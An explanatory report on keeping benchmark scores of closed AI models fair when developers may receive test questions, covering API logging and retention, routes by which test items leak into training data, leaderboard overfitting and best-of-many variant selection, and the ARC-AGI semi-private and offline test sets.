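# Testing closed AI models fairly when their developers may have seen the questions

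## What the developer of a hosted model can see during a test

People compare AI models mostly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Evaluators call each question a test item, and the items that count towards the score make up the test set. Cruz and Aji argue in *LLM Olympiad* (2026) that benchmark rankings increasingly influence which models organizations deploy and which safety claims people trust.

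An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download, modify and run these open-weight models without going through the developer, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control. Outsiders reach these closed models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and get replies. Auditors call this black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as being able to query the model and observe its outputs but not inspect its weights or intermediate computations. Most outside evaluations currently work this way.

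Anyone who tests a closed model must send the test questions to the company that developed it. That company has a commercial interest in the result and could, at least in principle, keep the questions and train its next model on them.

### The path of one question

Suppose an evaluator has written a multiple-choice chemistry question and never published it. Software called a harness reads the question from a file on her computer, adds instructions such as "reply with a single letter", and sends the result to the developer as a request. The request also includes a code that identifies her account, the name of the model she wants, and settings such as how much reasoning the model may do. It normally doesn't include the correct answer, which stays on her computer.

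Encryption protects the question only until it reaches the developer's side of the connection, where it is decrypted into readable text. For its US and European regional addresses, for example, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt incoming traffic. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that an evaluator cannot simply run a secret test through an ordinary API because the model's owner receives the prompts in plain text.

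When a request arrives, the developer can record the time, the account, the network address and the model requested. Google removes network addresses and account identifiers from its records once it has approved a customer for zero data retention, a commitment not to store the inputs and outputs of that customer's requests. Its ordinary records can evidently include those addresses and identifiers.

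Automated filters then check the request for misuse. OpenAI's monitoring logs may contain the prompt, the response and the filters' verdicts. Under Google's *Additional usage policies*, authorized employees may read whatever the filters flag. A school chemistry question will pass unnoticed, but many safety tests consist of questions about weapons or hacking, which the filters are meant to detect. So the tests that evaluators most want to keep secret are among the most likely to be read by a person and to be kept longest. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven.

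Next the model computes its answer. The servers may store some of the intermediate numerical results so that a later request with the same opening runs faster. OpenAI may keep these results, encrypted, for up to 24 hours. The developer can also record the model's full chain of reasoning, including any part it does not send to the customer. Finally, the developer can keep a copy of the reply as it returns to the harness, which compares the answer letter with the one in the evaluator's file.

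At this stage the developer could hold the question and the model's answer, but not the evaluator's verdict on it. This offers little protection for multiple-choice chemistry, since a competent chemist can work out the right letter. Even that protection can disappear if the evaluator has a second language model mark the answers, as many do. If that model is also hosted, the marking request may give the company running it the question, the answer and the marking guide. A test is also easy to spot, because several hundred requests with the same text around each question, often with repeated attempts at each item, do not look like ordinary customer traffic.

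How much a developer logs of what it could log depends on its policies. OpenAI stores monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and outputs for 55 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models, for which it requires 30-day retention. All three promise not to train on what paying API customers send unless the customer agrees.

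The evaluator's choice of service also affects how long a developer keeps her questions and whether it may use them. If she submits them in bulk through Anthropic's batch service, the company stores them for 29 days. If she uses OpenAI's built-in evaluation service, they remain until she deletes them. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allows the company to use content from its free tier to develop its products, so an evaluator who runs a private test on the free tier has consented to that use of her questions. She cannot check whether the companies follow these policies, because she receives only the model's replies.

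### Running the model on the evaluator's side

By contrast, an evaluator can run a downloadable model herself, without sending the questions to its developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this in April 2026 when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It ran the model on rented cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, to rule out errors in the set-up. It could then use PortBench, its own unpublished test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language, without sending DeepSeek any of the questions.

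On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, they scored 44% and 60%. Across all its tests, CAISI placed DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months. Contamination is one possible reason for such a difference, but its effect cannot be isolated from CAISI's figures, because GPQA-Diamond and PortBench measure different skills and a developer may report the benchmarks that suit its model.

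An evaluator who hosts a model herself on rented processors still has to trust the company renting them out, which could in theory inspect what runs on them. That company is usually not the developer of the model she is testing.

### Why a familiar question stops measuring ability

A model's score on a sample of 200 chemistry questions matters because it predicts performance on the countless others that a user might ask. The prediction holds only if the model has to work out the test questions in the same way as it would any new one. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that good reasoning questions tend to be hard to solve and easy to check. A model that can recall the answer doesn't have to solve the question, so its correct answer no longer helps predict how it will do on new ones.

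A little arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Let p be the share of new questions that a model can solve, and let c be the share of the test set that it has memorized. If it answers every memorized question correctly, its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that can solve half of all new questions (p = 0.5) and has memorized a fifth of the test (c = 0.2) will score 60%, ten points more than it would without memorization, though it knows no more chemistry. Real memorization is patchier, and the gain can be much smaller. But it can also be substantial. Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which researchers wrote new questions to mirror a popular set of school mathematics problems, and the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13%.

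Much of the public argument about leaked tests runs together three things that the chemistry example can keep apart.

Exposure means that the developer has received test questions or answers, whether or not it used them. For example, if an evaluator sends 200 questions through the API and the developer logs them for 30 days, then deletes them without changing any model, the test has still been exposed.

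Contamination means that test questions or answers have entered a model's training data. This happens, for example, if an engineer at the developer collects difficult customer prompts as training material and 40 of the chemistry questions are among them. Questions can also enter the training data without passing through the API. If a colleague of the evaluator posts them on a public forum, a developer may scrape them along with the rest of the web and never notice. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) distinguish training on the raw text of a test from training on its answers, and regard the second as the most harmful case, one that completely invalidates the result.

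Format training means training on material that resembles a test without containing its questions. Suppose a developer has never received any of the 200 questions but commissions 10,000 others on the same topics, with the same number of options and the same style of wrong answer. The model may learn some chemistry from them, and it will also learn the patterns of this kind of exam. Keeping the questions secret does little to prevent this, because a developer can imitate the test from a published description and a few sample questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the ten government members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats a test's format as a contamination risk alongside its contents, because training on either may raise a model's score above what it would achieve on unseen material.

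Sculley and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which evaluators should consider a test leaked from the moment anyone shares it online or sends it "over the wire" to a model. This is a prudent assumption when planning a test, because the evaluator cannot observe what happens to her questions afterwards, but it overstates what developers do by treating every exposure as contamination. It also limits each question to one round of testing, so evaluators need new questions for every round. The proposal came from staff of Kaggle, a Google-owned company that runs AI competitions, and it recommends competitions as the remedy.

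### Two secrets that get in each other's way

Evaluators want to keep their questions secret because a good private test takes skill to write and loses value as it leaks. Developers don't want to share their models' weights, which took enormous investment to produce and could give dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them. Either side could solve the problem by sharing its secret, but neither has much reason to. Trask and colleagues, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator the unprotected weights of a leading closed model to keep a benchmark secret.

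The evaluator usually sends the questions to the developer's servers and relies on a contract or a promise of zero data retention. Sculley and colleagues observe that this requires trusting the provider not to change its policy later, and trusting everyone who handles the data to follow the policy without error. The second is harder to guarantee because someone can break the policy by accident. Some benchmark makers accept part of the risk and use semi-private sets, which are unpublished questions that they send to developers' servers. Others have begun to try secure enclaves, protected hardware whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, hoping to keep both the questions and the model secret.

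### Four questions about a score

When someone disputes the score of a closed model, four separate matters are usually at stake:

1. Did the developer receive the test? The evaluator can often settle this from her own records of what she sent and to whom, although a leak by another route may escape her.
2. Did the developer use it? The best evidence lies in the company's training data and access logs, which outsiders seldom see.
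3. Did that use raise the score? A comparison with fresh questions of equal difficulty can help here, even when the training data remain secret.
4. Is the model that took the test the one on sale? A score can be free of any leak and still describe a product that customers never get.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. A developer may receive a test and delete it, or train on a few items without measurable effect. The fourth question would still matter if no test ever leaked. Cruz and Aji warn that a hosted model can change during a test, or pass requests to undisclosed components, without the evaluator noticing. Such changes can also lower a score. The International Network advises evaluators to investigate results that differ greatly from published ones, because a provider's configuration changes or cost-saving compression of the weights can degrade a model's answers.

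A single model's score is fair if it predicts how the model on sale would do on new questions of the same kind, under conditions the evaluator has stated. The score can still be fair after some exposure to the test questions, provided the exposure did not change the result.

Comparing models from different developers requires further controls. Testers must mark every model the same way and should give each the same time and computing budget. The International Network suggests that prompts can differ when the aim is to find out the best each model can do, since wording that suits one model may hamper another. CAISI held the harness and budgets constant, and committed to its set of tests in advance so that it could not pick them by their results. The number of attempts also matters. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that companies tested as many as 27 private variants on one public leaderboard before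 releasing a model, and disclosed only the best result. A company that does this has an advantage over one that enters a single model, even if neither has seen the questions.

The evaluator should also make developers' exposure to her questions as equal as she can. If she tests one company's model in March and a rival's in September, the first company has had her questions on its servers for six months by the time it launches a successor. Sculley and colleagues would test all the models at the same time, while the questions are new to all of them. This solves the timing problem for one round, but it doesn't make the questions safe to reuse in the next. It also can't equalize exposure between hosted and downloadable models, because only hosted models require her to send the test to their developers. Cruz and Aji would therefore report the two groups separately, with the hosted models in a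 tier of lower assurance.

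## How test questions reach developers

Apart from receiving test questions through its API, a developer can collect them from the web, or get them from researchers who paste them into an ordinary chat window. It can even learn something about a test it has never seen, from the scores alone. None of this requires anyone to cheat. (Some developers hold the questions openly because they paid for the test, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.)

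### Public copies on the web

Developers train language models largely on text that automated programs called crawlers gather from the web. Many test makers publish their questions and answers online for others to use, and crawlers gather these too. Researchers who searched C4, a web collection that developers have used to train several models, found the test sets of several benchmarks in it, copied from the code-sharing site GitHub. Sainz and colleagues describe this case and two others that OpenAI itself disclosed. A bug in OpenAI's filtering software let several benchmarks into GPT-3's training data, and parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, accidentally got into GPT-4's. OpenAI then stopped using BIG-bench to evaluate GPT-4.

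Public tests still get into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four recent open-weight models a few solved examples and one question from a public test, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%. ERNIE's text probably didn't come from API logs, because evaluators don't normally send the official answers. ERNIE had probably trained on a copy of the published file, but the experiment can't show whether a crawler picked it up or somebody at the company added it.

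A public copy can affect a score only if a crawler finds it, the developer's filters miss it, and training leaves some trace of it in the weights. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, point out that a filter that searches for exact matches misses any copy with slightly altered wording. A looser search takes a lot of computation on collections this large, and the developer has to repeat it for every test and every new batch of data.

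The answers may be online even if the test maker never published them. If the task is to judge whether a product review is favorable, the reviewer's star rating is probably next to the text on the original web page. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix real bugs in public software, and the projects' fixes are also public. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, ran 40 web searches about 20 of the benchmark's tasks. Thirty-five searches returned a page related to the task among the first ten results, and seven gave direct access to the correct fix. A model with a search tool could find such a page during the test and copy the fix without having trained on it. These searches show only that models had the opportunity. But on another benchmark, GAIA, a system taking the test visited sites with copies of it 29 times, according to the leaderboard's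 records.

Test makers can easily hide their questions from crawlers. Jacovi and colleagues suggest putting the questions in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. People can open the archive, but a crawler will collect only scrambled text. A license that forbids adapted copies should discourage users from posting the unscrambled version. These measures wouldn't stop a developer who wanted the test, but they help developers who would rather not train on it.

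### Logs of earlier testing rounds

Keeping a test off the web protects it only until someone runs it on a company's hosted model. Jacovi and colleagues, much like Sculley and colleagues, would then treat the questions as compromised for all of that company's later models, unless the company promises not to train on them. They also assume that developers want clean tests and don't set out to cheat. Even so, the questions can end up in training data through a series of ordinary decisions.

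Suppose the evaluator with 200 unpublished chemistry questions tests a model in March under terms that let the developer use her data, or under stricter terms that an engineer fails to apply to one copy of the logs. Sainz and colleagues note that companies have a strong commercial incentive to look through what users send and retrain their models on weak areas. If the developer does this with a program that picks out difficult prompts, the program is more likely to pick her questions than an ordinary customer's requests, because she wrote them to be difficult. To protect customers' privacy, the program also removes account details, which are the best clue that the questions belong to a test.

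The developer now needs good answers to train on, so it pays chemists or uses a stronger model to write them. Jacovi and colleagues warn that a company may label test questions this way without knowing they come from a test. The training data then contain her questions with correct answers, although her own answers never left her computer.

Before training, the developer runs a filter that compares the data with known benchmarks. The filter doesn't check for her test, because she has kept it secret, so the model that the company launches in September has trained on part of it. If other developers train on that model's output, their models may pick up some of the test, and Jacovi and colleagues would count those models as contaminated too.

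They present the labeling step as a risk but do not document a case of it. The chain can also break at many points. A ban on training with customers' data should stop it at the start, provided every copy of the log carries the restriction. If the ban fails, the logs may expire before anyone uses them, the program may not select her questions, or 200 items may have no measurable effect on a model trained on millions of others.

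An evaluator can also send the answers along with the questions. Yang and colleagues examined nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). They confirmed that in four of the set-ups, the testing software had leaked test tasks, answers or other hidden material into places such as the prompts and worked examples. If the developer hosts the model, it can then log the answers as well as the questions.

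### Researchers' everyday use of chatbots

In 2022 and 2023, academic researchers gave OpenAI many test questions by trying out ChatGPT. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) tried to count these questions. They searched publication databases and conference proceedings for work that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between ChatGPT's launch in late November 2022 and early October 2023. They found 255 papers, 212 of them relevant. They then checked whether the researchers behind each relevant paper had used the API or the chat website, because OpenAI's terms at the time of the review allowed it to train on conversations from the website but not on API traffic.

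In 90 of the 212 papers (about 42%), the researchers used the ChatGPT website. Together, they exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, more than half of which leaked almost completely. Some researchers included the correct answers, either as worked examples or so that ChatGPT could mark other systems' work. Others used questions they never published, which may have made OpenAI the only outside organization with a copy.

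The total is a rough estimate. When researchers didn't report how much of a dataset they had used, Balloccu and colleagues usually assumed all of it, which may inflate the total. They also counted only the largest leak when several papers used the same dataset, which may lower it. The total includes material that the datasets' makers intended for training, as well as test questions, because about 94% of the samples came from datasets that researchers had used whole or without specifying which part.

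The review measured exposure, so it could not show whether OpenAI trained on any of these samples or whether doing so raised a score. Balloccu and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT improved, after an update, on a benchmark it had already been exposed to, but a general improvement in the model could have produced the same result. They also doubt that a company could reliably remove test questions from its logs, since researchers surround them with instructions, shorten them or deliberately alter their wording.

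Providers' terms have changed since then. OpenAI could also train on what customers sent through its API until March 1, 2023, when it opened the ChatGPT models to API users. Researchers' use of the website then fell rapidly, although some kept using it until September, often because it was free. By January 2024, website users could ask OpenAI not to train on their conversations. Providers now don't train on paying API customers' data by default, but that still doesn't cover Google's free tier. So if the chemistry evaluator's colleagues have already tried out some of her questions, she needs to know both the company and the product they used.

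### What scores give away

Even if a test's questions and answers never leave the evaluator's machines, the developer learns its model's scores, and a long series of scores can reveal more than the evaluator intended.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in Kaggle competitions. Competitors get the test questions, but the organizers keep the answers. Each competitor submits a list of guesses, gets back a score, and may try again. On a test with 4,000 yes-or-no questions, someone who knows nothing about the subject could submit 400 lists of coin flips. Every list would score close to 50%, but about half would score slightly higher by luck. The competitor could then keep only those lists and answer each question by majority vote among them. The vote combines their small advantages, so by a rough calculation the new list would score about 57%, though the competitor would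 still score about 50% on any other set of questions.

Blum and Hardt proved that the false gain from this method grows at least in proportion to

√(k / n)

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. Four times as many submissions therefore bring about twice the gain. In their simulation, the organizers used 4,000 of 12,000 answers for the live leaderboard. The leaderboard score kept improving as submissions accumulated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 questions stayed at chance.

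Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This hides the small fluctuations that the coin-flip method depends on. The largest possible error then grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But most competitors don't attack a leaderboard this way. In 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest on photograph quality, Blum and Hardt found little sign that competitors had fitted their entries to the live scores.

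Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that four competitions on ARC-AGI, a test made up of visual puzzles, had used the same 100 private puzzles, unchanged since 2019. Competitors had received roughly 10,000 scores on them, and each score, they write, could extract "a tiny but non-zero amount of information" about the hidden puzzles. In the 2024 competition, entries ran without internet access, so scores were the main way this information could leak. A competitor could keep every change to a program that raised its score and undo every change that lowered it. Over thousands of rounds, this can fit the program to those 100 puzzles without its author ever seeing one. Submitting random answers would not have worked, because each answer is a grid of colored squares and a random grid is almost never right.

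Chollet and colleagues proposed using one set of puzzles for scores during a competition and another for the final result. The next version of the test did this, with 120 puzzles in each set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Organizers can also limit how often each team submits, but teams can get around this by opening more accounts. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) quotes the organizers of a dental-scan competition, who found that supposedly separate accounts had identical scores on many test cases and removed the duplicates.

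### Picking the best of 27

A developer can also enter several versions of a model in a single round of testing and publish the best result. This lets it benefit from luck without learning anything about the questions.

The best-known evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the period leading up to the Llama 4 release, and that Google had ten between January and March 2025. The site did not require developers to publish the ratings of all their variants. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models also compete on the site.

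The effect is easiest to see on a fixed test. Suppose that a developer enters 27 variants of a model in a test of 100 questions, and that each variant can answer exactly half of all questions of that kind. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true accuracy by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of 27 will on average land about two standard errors above the truth. The developer can therefore expect to announce a score of about 60% for a model whose true accuracy is 50%. On 100 fresh questions, the same variant would on average score 50% again.

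The expected overstatement depends on how many variants the developer tries and how long the test is:

| Variants tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 4.0 points |

In practice, the overstatement will usually be smaller, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the ten points become five.

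The size of the gain on Chatbot Arena itself is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper puts the gain at about 50 rating points from testing 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from testing ten in another. LMArena, which operates the site, rejected these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had chosen how widely the variants' ratings would spread, and that this choice determined the result. Its own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's position, adds that some variants really are better than others, and that helping a developer find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair objection to Singh and colleagues' simulation, which mixes real differences with luck. The calculation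 above excludes real differences by treating all the variants as equally able.

Singh and colleagues also tried the practice on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is true, but a developer allowed to publish the higher of two ratings still gains from the noise.

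LMArena's stronger argument is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of a lucky start fades as new votes come in. A fixed test has no such correction, because the questions that happened to suit the winning variant will suit it again whenever anyone repeats the test. Only new questions will show that the variant's score was partly luck.

Private testing on Chatbot Arena also gives the developer visitors' prompts, and each extra variant brings in more. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. These prompts help somewhat to predict later ones, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

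Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data to see what a developer could gain from it. They compared each version with the same opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The 70% version did slightly worse than the version without Arena data on MMLU, a general knowledge test. LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, whereas human visitors judge answers on the live site. The experiment also can't show whether any developer has trained on Arena data to raise its rating.

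The site, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated in April, a model that developers tested privately gets only a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after its release. Developers may still test several variants before a release and receive the results privately, and Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests.

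## Semi-private and offline test sets: the ARC-AGI example

François Chollet devised ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test, in 2019. Four competitions used the same 100 private questions, but the test now has two hidden sets with different levels of protection. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs the test. It sends one set to developers' servers to measure closed models and keeps the other for a competition in which every entry runs offline.

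### The puzzles and who sees them

An ARC-AGI task is a puzzle that shows two or more pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result. In an easy task, the rule might be to keep the largest shape, paint it red and erase everything else. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colors, and the test-taker gets two attempts at each answer. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, every task has a different rule and requires only notions that children acquire by about age four, such as objects and simple counting.

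ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but has harder rules. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with 30 for the first version. The third version, released a year later, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. The formula divides the baseline by the player's count and squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline on a level gets 1% for it.

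Each version has a public set for evaluation or demonstration and two hidden sets:

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 tasks | 100 tasks (added in 2024) | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to developers' servers and uses them to score commercial models on its Verified Leaderboard. Only a few trusted partners have the fully private tasks, which decide the final ranking in the yearly competition. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that the live leaderboard scores in the ARC-AGI-2 competition also come from the semi-private set.

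ARC Prize keeps public-set scores for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard because the people who build a system may have studied the public games. To demonstrate the problem, it used a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. The public games can still show how a model plays. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models' scores (0.43% and 0.18%) come from the semi-private set, while the replays come from the public one. Readers can study the models' reasoning without seeing a hidden game, but they can't use these replays to check the official scores.

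### Why ARC Prize added a semi-private set

The 2024 competition banned internet access and limited computing power. Entrants couldn't use GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5, which ran only on their developers' servers, although many people wanted to know how these models would do. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* announced a second leaderboard that allowed internet access and capped spending instead of computing power.

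At first, this leaderboard ranked systems by their scores on the public tasks. But the solutions to those tasks were on GitHub, where many developers get training data. ARC Prize needed hidden tasks to check the scores, but using the fully private ones would have exposed the set that decided the competition. It therefore created another hidden set and accepted that developers' servers would receive it.

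### The rules for testing closed models

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time" from the semi-private set. ARC Prize guards against this mainly through zero data retention agreements with every provider it tests and a new version of ARC-AGI roughly every year. It also monitors the gap between models' public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak. Data retention became publicly disputed in June 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5.

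The yearly schedule is recent. More than five years passed between the first version and the second, and one year between the second and the third. A new version also doesn't protect the old one, because people still cite the old version's scores while its hidden tasks become more exposed.

Several of the other rules limit what leaves ARC Prize's hands or what a developer can do with it:

- ARC Prize does not turn on web search, because a model could put a hidden task into a search query and so leak it to the web.
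- It runs each configuration of a model once and does not average several runs.
- It tells developers not to use its evaluations as a tool for improving a model step by step.
- It tests commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million in gross revenue a month.

*ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the ban on web search may not stop a closed model from using its own tools behind the API, where the evaluator can't see them. Running the test only once saves money and sends the questions out fewer times. It also stops a developer from asking for repeated attempts and publishing the luckiest result. But ARC Prize often tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort, so a company that quotes only the highest score still benefits a little from chance.

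The revenue threshold exists because large companies face "commercial generalization pressure against benchmark overfitting". A company with many paying customers will lose them if its model is good at puzzles and bad at everything else. That pressure discourages companies from building a model around ARC-AGI, but it offers little protection against a small leak. Training on 120 extra puzzles would probably not make a large model worse at anything customers pay for, and a high score helps to sell it. In 2025, all four of the largest American developers reported ARC-AGI results with their models. The threshold may do more good by keeping the tasks away from companies that ARC Prize has no reason to trust.

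The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but ARC Prize spent $26,000 on a semi-private run of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to its own *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A cap matters for fairness because many models score higher with a larger budget. If evaluators waive it for one developer, they should offer the same budget to the others or report the scores separately.

Some of the companies being tested also help pay for the test. Five AI labs became sponsors of ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize started its program of verified scores. Under the policy, sponsors get no access to the hidden sets and no say over what ARC Prize publishes. A panel of outside academics reviews the methods but does not check each result.

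### Running the competition offline

To keep the hidden tasks from leaking, the yearly competition has teams send their programs, including any model weights, to Kaggle. Kaggle runs each program on its own machines without an internet connection and returns a score. The programs can read the tasks but can't send them to the teams.

Offline testing prevents questions from leaking during the test, but it can't undo an earlier leak. Many entries use open-weight models that other companies trained. If one of those companies had trained its model on leaked semi-private tasks, entries using that model would score too high on the live leaderboard. The final ranking avoids this problem because it uses tasks that ARC Prize has never sent to a developer's API.

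It also depends on trust in Kaggle, which runs the entries on the private tasks. Kaggle belongs to Google, whose Gemini models appear on ARC Prize's other leaderboard. Entrants also have to trust Kaggle with their weights. In practice, the format excludes closed models, because OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give a leading model to a rival's subsidiary, fit it onto the competition's hardware and, to win a prize, publish the solution.

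A Nvidia team called NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize (2025) announced the result, it also gave the best verified results from commercial models:

| System | Task set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, offline winner | Fully private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 54% | about $30 |

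The systems in this table differ in much more than their exposure to the questions. The table therefore doesn't show that 24% is the clean score and the rest is inflation from leakage, or that open models were far behind.

The systems answered different tasks and had very different resources. Opus 4.5 cost 11 times as much per task as NVARC's program, and Poetiq's system cost about 150 times as much. Resources can affect scores greatly even when the model and the task set stay the same. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself, at $0.81 per task. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other developers' models, raised this to 54% by having the model write, check and revise its solutions. That 23-point gain is larger than the gap between NVARC and Opus 4.5.

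The preparation also differed. NVARC built its entry for this test by training a model with only four billion parameters on artificial puzzles, then letting it adjust its weights to each new task during the competition. Opus 4.5 is a general-purpose product. The competition's live leaderboard makes it possible to compare the two on the semi-private tasks, which would remove the difference in questions but not the differences in computing power and preparation.

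Offline scores rose sharply in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes, for example, how one entry scored 87.22% on the live leaderboard. It uses an open-weight Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run for twelve hours on four modest processors. Separate copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another step inspects and revises the answers.

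These results are still weak evidence of how a particular closed model would do under the same conditions. But they show that a system can score above 90% on tasks that no developer has received through an API, so a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is not in itself a sign of a leak.

### Looking for a leak in the score gap

ARC Prize can't inspect developers' training data, so it looks for leaks by comparing scores. Developers can train freely on the public tasks, and a model trained on them should score higher on those tasks than on the semi-private ones. If the semi-private tasks also leak into training, that gap should shrink, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of a leak.

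The first results from 2024 show how hard a gap is to interpret:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's GPT-4o system | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| icecuber, a 2020 competition winner | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

The program with the largest gap searches through combinations of hand-written operations and contains no language model, so it can't have picked up the public solutions from a crawl of GitHub. But its author could have chosen operations that suited the public tasks. ARC Prize listed four possible causes for the gaps: small samples, contamination, overfitting to the public examples, and easier public tasks. Chollet and colleagues also suspected that the sets were not equally hard for people. A gap of 22 points is too large to be chance, but the other causes can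 produce the same pattern.

The gap between public and semi-private scores can also narrow without a leak. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 with two computing budgets. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 82.8% on the public tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones with the smaller budget. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 91.5% and 87.5%. The gap shrank from 7.1 points to 4.0, even though both results came from the same round of testing.

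The explanation is that scores can't exceed 100%, so a gap has less and less room as both scores approach it. A comparison of odds makes this clearer. The odds of a correct answer are the share of tasks solved divided by the share missed:

odds = p / (1 − p)

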